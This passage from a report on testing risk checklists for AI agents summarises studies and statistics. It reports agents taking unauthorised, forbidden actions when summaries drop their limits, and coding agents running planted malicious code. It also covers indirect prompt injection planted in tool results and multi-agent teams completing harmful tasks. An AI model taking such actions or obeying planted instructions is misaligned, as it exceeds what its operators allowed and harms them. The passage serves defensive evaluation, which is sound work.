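| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One | 0% | 8% | 24% if it is untrusted input, otherwise 0% |
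| Two | 0% | 16% | 24% if one is untrusted input, otherwise 0% |
| All three | 24% | 24% | 24% |

The Rule of Two depends on the first pattern being roughly right. If the company tolerates serious harm in at most 1% of these tasks, the rule fails if any version with two properties clearly exceeds that rate. The rule is needlessly strict if the version with all three stays clearly below 1%, even against attackers who adapt to it.

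If a version causes no serious harm in 300 different tasks, its true rate of serious harm is probably below about 1%, so testing all eight versions this way would require 2,400 runs. The tasks have to be different because 300 repetitions of one request could show only that the agent handles that request safely. *Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026) warns that repeating an identical request isn't the same as collecting independent observations, especially when the model is set to give the same response every time.

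Several details could spoil the test:

- An assistant that can't open the mailbox will be safe because it can't do its job. The tasks should be possible in all eight versions, and the researchers should record how often each version completes them.
- Two of the properties contain an "or". Testing private data and sensitive systems separately, along with external communication and changes of state, would require 2⁵ = 32 versions.
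- The agent may cause harm by mistake, without any attack. The researchers should count such mistakes separately.
- The agent may notice that it is in a test. Zhao and colleagues say that results carry over to real use only for the signs of oversight that were present during testing.

### What experiments on agents have found

*The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with the same 2 × 2 × 2 structure but different factors. The researchers tested five models on simulated office and technical work, such as sorting mail and releasing software, with no attacker. They varied whether the agent was under pressure to finish, whether a summary of its earlier work left out the limits on what it was allowed to do, and whether a forbidden action was available. The agent could always finish the task without that action.

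Across 1,200 runs, agents took unauthorised actions at these rates:

| Factors present | Number of factors | Runs with an unauthorised action |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% |
| Pressure | 1 | 0% |
| Missing limits | 1 | 0% |
| Forbidden action available | 1 | 9% |
| Pressure and missing limits | 2 | 0% |
| Pressure and forbidden action available | 2 | 10% |
| Missing limits and forbidden action available | 2 | 49% |
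| All three | 3 | 61% |

A tally would give every pair of factors the same risk score, although their rates range from 0% to 49%. This supports the earlier argument that which factors are present can matter more than how many.

In four of the eight conditions, the forbidden action wasn't available to the agent, so the design guaranteed a rate of 0%. The runs where the action was available are more informative. Averaged over both levels of pressure, the rate in those runs was 9% when the agent still had its limits and 55% when it didn't.

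The researchers then tested agents in ten new areas of work, with pressure and a forbidden action in every run. Agents took unauthorised actions in 62% of 250 runs without the limits, and in none with the limits restored. They were also safe in all 100 runs where a summary shortened the history but kept the limits. Few checklists cover whether an agent's instructions survive when software condenses its history, and this result suggests that they should.

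The published intervals understate the uncertainty in these rates. The 55% comes from 300 runs covering only six areas of work, with five repetitions of each condition. The share of runs with unauthorised actions, averaged over all eight conditions, ranged from 2% in one area to 39% in another, so testing different areas could have produced a very different overall rate.

#### The same agent on different tasks

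In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied coding agents working in software projects that contained planted malicious code. They combined four types of task, four ways of phrasing the request and three sets of additional instructions into 48 conditions, with 1,920 runs in total. The main experiment used the same agent and model throughout.

| Task | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
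| Run the project's tests | 45.5% |
| Install and build the project | 24.9% |
| Add a feature | 14.8% |
| Fix a bug | 8.6% |

A checklist of the agent's properties would produce the same result in all four rows, even though the highest rate is about five times the lowest. A company should therefore test an agent on the mix of tasks its staff give it. If an agent spent 80% of its time running tests and 20% fixing bugs, the average rate would be 38%. If the proportions were reversed, it would be 16%.

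Adding security instructions made the agent warn users more often but didn't clearly reduce successful attacks, often because the warning came after the harmful code had run. Security instructions alone are therefore weak evidence that an agent is safe.

#### A property whose direction changes

In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) tested whether splitting work among several agents helps a malicious user get harmful tasks done. They compared a single agent with various teams on the same tasks. The table shows their results for GPT-4o, a fairly old model, in teams led by a coordinating agent.

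| Type of work | Harmful tasks completed by a lone agent | By different teams |
|---|---|---|
| Web browsing | 10% | 3% to 38% |
| Writing code | 9% | 14% to 26% |
| Using a desktop computer | 5% | 2% to 9% |

AIVSS always adds points for working with other agents. The results support this for code, where every team completed more harmful tasks than the lone agent, but less consistently for browsing, where some teams completed fewer. The safest browsing team had a coordinator that checked in after every action, but the same arrangement completed 25% of the harmful coding tasks, close to the worst result. The difference between 3% and 10% is based on only 100 tasks, so it is weak evidence that this team was safer. The increase to 38% is much clearer.

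The low rates for desktop work are weak evidence of safety, because these agents were probably too incompetent to do much harm. The single agent completed only 2% of the harmless desktop tasks, and the teams completed none. Newer models could behave quite differently.

Access to data may not have a constant effect either. In *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (2026), giving an agent more sensitive material didn't steadily increase how much an attacker could extract. *CONTRA* (2026) found that personal agents were more likely to take harmful actions when a timer started them than when a user did, partly because they tended not to ask for confirmation. The paper doesn't give rates for this comparison, but how an agent starts work is easy to record and test.

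#### Finding out why an attack failed

A test also needs to record whether the agent saw the planted text. Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, planted instructions in the result of an agent's first, second or later tool call. With a small model, attacks succeeded in 12 of 20 trials when the instructions were in the first result and in 4 of 20 when they were in the second.

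In 13 of the trials at the second position, the agent finished before reaching the planted text, so this result is not good evidence of a large increase in resistance. When the agent did reach the text, the attack succeeded in 12 of 18 trials at the first position (67%) and 4 of 7 at the second (57%). These rates are too close to distinguish with so few trials. A longer task could therefore have exposed the agent to attacks that it avoided here only by finishing early.

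Rashidi varied one factor at a time, so his experiments can't show whether two factors are more dangerous together. That requires a factorial design.

### Rivals the checklist should beat

A checklist can predict better than chance and still add nothing to a simpler method. The company should compare it with these alternatives on the same agents:

- the single best property, such as whether the agent acts without approval
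- experienced reviewers who don't use the checklist
- a statistical model fitted to past outcomes
- flagging every agent

If a single property works as well as the whole checklist, the other questions waste reviewers' time. If experts are just as accurate without the checklist, it might still make their decisions faster or more consistent. Comparing the checklist with a fitted model shows whether the company has enough past cases to improve on equal weights. Flagging every agent would catch all the dangerous ones, so the checklist has to save enough needless reviews to make up for the dangerous agents it misses.

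The comparison should use agents that were not used to design the checklist. For example, the company could choose its questions, weights and cut-off using agents launched before July, then test them on agents launched afterwards. This also shows whether the checklist still works after models and tools have changed. Agents built from the same template should all be in the same group, because otherwise a method could score well just because the test agents are near-copies of those used to design it.

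The methods should also flag the same number of agents. The earlier tally flagged 207 of 1,000 agents and caught nine of the ten dangerous ones, so the company could ask its experts to choose 207 agents for review. But if the experts caught eight, the company couldn't conclude that the tally was better. With only ten dangerous agents, a tally with a measured sensitivity of 90% could plausibly have a true sensitivity anywhere from about 60% to 98%. Several companies could pool their results, or one company could use attack tests to find more dangerous agents than its incident records contain.

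### How incident records mislead

#### Controls can make a good checklist look bad

Suppose a company uses a checklist to rate 200 agents high risk and 800 low risk. Without extra controls, 10% of the high-risk agents and 2% of the low-risk agents would cause an incident. The company therefore restricts the high-risk agents, and their rate falls to 1%. It then records two incidents among the high-risk agents and 16 among the low-risk agents. The checklist helped prevent 18 incidents, but someone who compared only the incident rates would conclude that it had rated the riskier group low risk.

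To avoid this mistake, the company can run copies of some agents in a test environment without the extra controls. A comparison that only adjusts for each agent's controls could still mislead, because staff may put the strictest controls on agents that worry them for reasons not on the checklist.

#### Monitoring can make a useless checklist look good

Companies miss some incidents, and they usually miss more where they monitor less closely. Suppose a checklist labels some agents high-risk, but 5% of agents cause an incident whether or not they have the label, so the checklist has no predictive value. If the company monitors the high-risk agents more closely and detects 80% of their incidents, but only 20% of incidents among the rest, the recorded rates will be 4% and 1%, and the high-risk agents will seem four times as likely to cause an incident.

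If specialists review in detail only the agents that the checklist flags, they cannot discover a dangerous agent that it passed, and the checklist's sensitivity will look perfect. The company should also send the specialists a random sample of agents that passed.

#### No incidents doesn't mean no risk

If the true incident rate is p and the agents are independent, the chance of seeing no incidents among 100 agents is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. This is 5% when p is about 3%, so seeing no incidents among 100 agents doesn't rule out a rate of 3%. For n agents with no incidents, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3 ÷ n.

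If the 793 agents that passed the earlier screen went a year without incidents, the upper limit on the rate would be about 0.4%, three times the actual share of dangerous agents in that example (0.13%). To support a claim that the rate is no higher than 0.13%, the company would need a clean record from about 2,300 agents.

Missed incidents weaken the evidence further. If the company learns of only one incident in three, no reports from 100 agents would still be compatible with a true rate of almost 9%. If the 100 agents were copies of one another, a single new attack could affect them all, so they would provide much less evidence than 100 different agents.

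### Is acting on the result worth the cost?

Sensitivity and specificity don't show whether a checklist is useful, because they leave out the costs of mistakes. Medical researchers use a measure called net benefit to include them:

net benefit = (dangerous agents flagged ÷ all agents) − (harmless agents flagged ÷ all agents) × t ÷ (1 − t)

Here t is the break-even probability. If t is 1%, the last fraction is 1 ÷ 99, so 99 needless reviews cancel out the benefit of catching one dangerous agent.

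In the fleet of 1,000 agents, the tally flagged 9 dangerous and 198 harmless agents. At a threshold of 1%, its net benefit is

0.009 − 0.198 × (0.01 ÷ 0.99) = 0.007.

This is as good as catching seven dangerous agents per 1,000 with no needless reviews. Reviewing every agent has a net benefit of 0.010 − 0.990 × (0.01 ÷ 0.99) = 0, the same as reviewing none. The table repeats the calculation for other thresholds and multiplies the results by 1,000 for readability. For comparison, it also includes a hypothetical single property that flags 8 dangerous agents and 100 harmless ones.

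| Break-even probability | Tally | Single property | Review everyone | Review no one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8.8 | 7.9 | 9.0 | 0 |
| 1% | 7.0 | 7.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2% | 5.0 | 6.0 | −10.2 | 0 |
| 5% | −1.4 | 2.7 | −42.1 | 0 |

At 0.1%, missing a dangerous agent does so much harm that the company should review every agent. At 1%, the tally and the single property are equally useful, even though the tally catches one more dangerous agent. At 5%, the tally is worse than doing nothing, but the single property is still worth using.

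The company should calculate net benefit for every threshold its managers consider reasonable. If they think the threshold is between 0.5% and 1.5%, both methods are useful, and the choice between them matters little. The company should also allow for uncertainty about sensitivity. If the tally caught only six of the ten dangerous agents and flagged the same harmless ones, its net benefit at 1% would fall from 7.0 to 4.0 per 1,000, but using the tally would still be better than reviewing every agent or none.

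### Does the checklist change decisions for the better?

A checklist that makes useful predictions may still have no effect if managers approve flagged agents anyway or developers have already made the changes it recommends. To measure its effect, the company has to compare what happens with and without the checklist.

Comparing results before and after a company introduces a checklist would be weak evidence, as it was in the surgical studies without control groups. If the company adopted the checklist in the same month as a more resistant model, people could credit the checklist with an improvement that came from the model.

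A staggered introduction avoids much of this problem. Suppose 12 departments adopt the checklist in random order, three each quarter. In the second quarter, six departments use it and six keep their normal reviews. A new model would affect both groups, so a difference between them would be better evidence that the checklist had an effect. Every department gets the checklist within a year, which may make managers more willing to accept the experiment.

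Randomising departments instead of individual agents makes sense because reviewers who have used the checklist on one agent can't easily forget it when they assess the next. But agents in the same department often have similar tools and managers, so 50 agents from one department provide less information than 50 from different departments.

Incidents will usually be too rare to serve as a trial's main outcome. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the incident rate from 1% to 0.5%, a simple trial would need about 4,700 agents in each group. A company could instead test a random sample of newly approved agents for serious weaknesses. If the checklist reduced the share with such a weakness from 30% to 15%, about 120 agents per group would be enough. A trial that randomised departments instead of individual agents would need more agents in both cases.

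The people running these attack tests shouldn't know which agents went through the checklist. They should also use attacks that developers couldn't have predicted from the checklist's questions, or the trial might only show that developers had learned to pass the test. The company should also record delays and abandoned projects, since a checklist could reduce the number of weaknesses just by discouraging departments from using agents.

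### What the current schemes report

AIVSS still rests on the worked examples and contributor survey described earlier, and neither tests whether reviewers agree. OWASP took the boundaries between its severity bands from CVSS for consistency, although it warns that the two kinds of score aren't directly comparable. There is no particular reason to expect 7.0 to be the right boundary between Medium and High for agents.

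OWASP plans to adjust the provisional mitigation factor using companies' reports, but this will also be difficult. AIVSS scores only rank findings, so if tests show that a safeguard reduces successful attacks from 60% to 6%, nobody can say how much the score should fall. OWASP would first need to know how often attacks succeed at different scores. It would also need reports from companies whose safeguards failed, and those companies may be less willing to share their results.

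*Beyond the Mandate* (2026) used AIVSS 0.5, an earlier version of the scheme, to score 48 threats to a system for payments by AI agents, and eight reached the High band. This shows that people outside the project can apply the scheme, but the researchers used the scores to rank threats and didn't check them against later attacks.

The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* includes seven illustrative profiles scored by its designers and reports no test of how often different users reach the same result. Members of the designers' community stress-tested a list of coding assistants' capabilities, but that list doesn't affect an agent's tier.

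The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two are based on known attacks and reasoning, and a factorial test would add to that support. None of the experiments by Ying and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues, or Hagag and colleagues switches the Rule of Two's three properties on and off.
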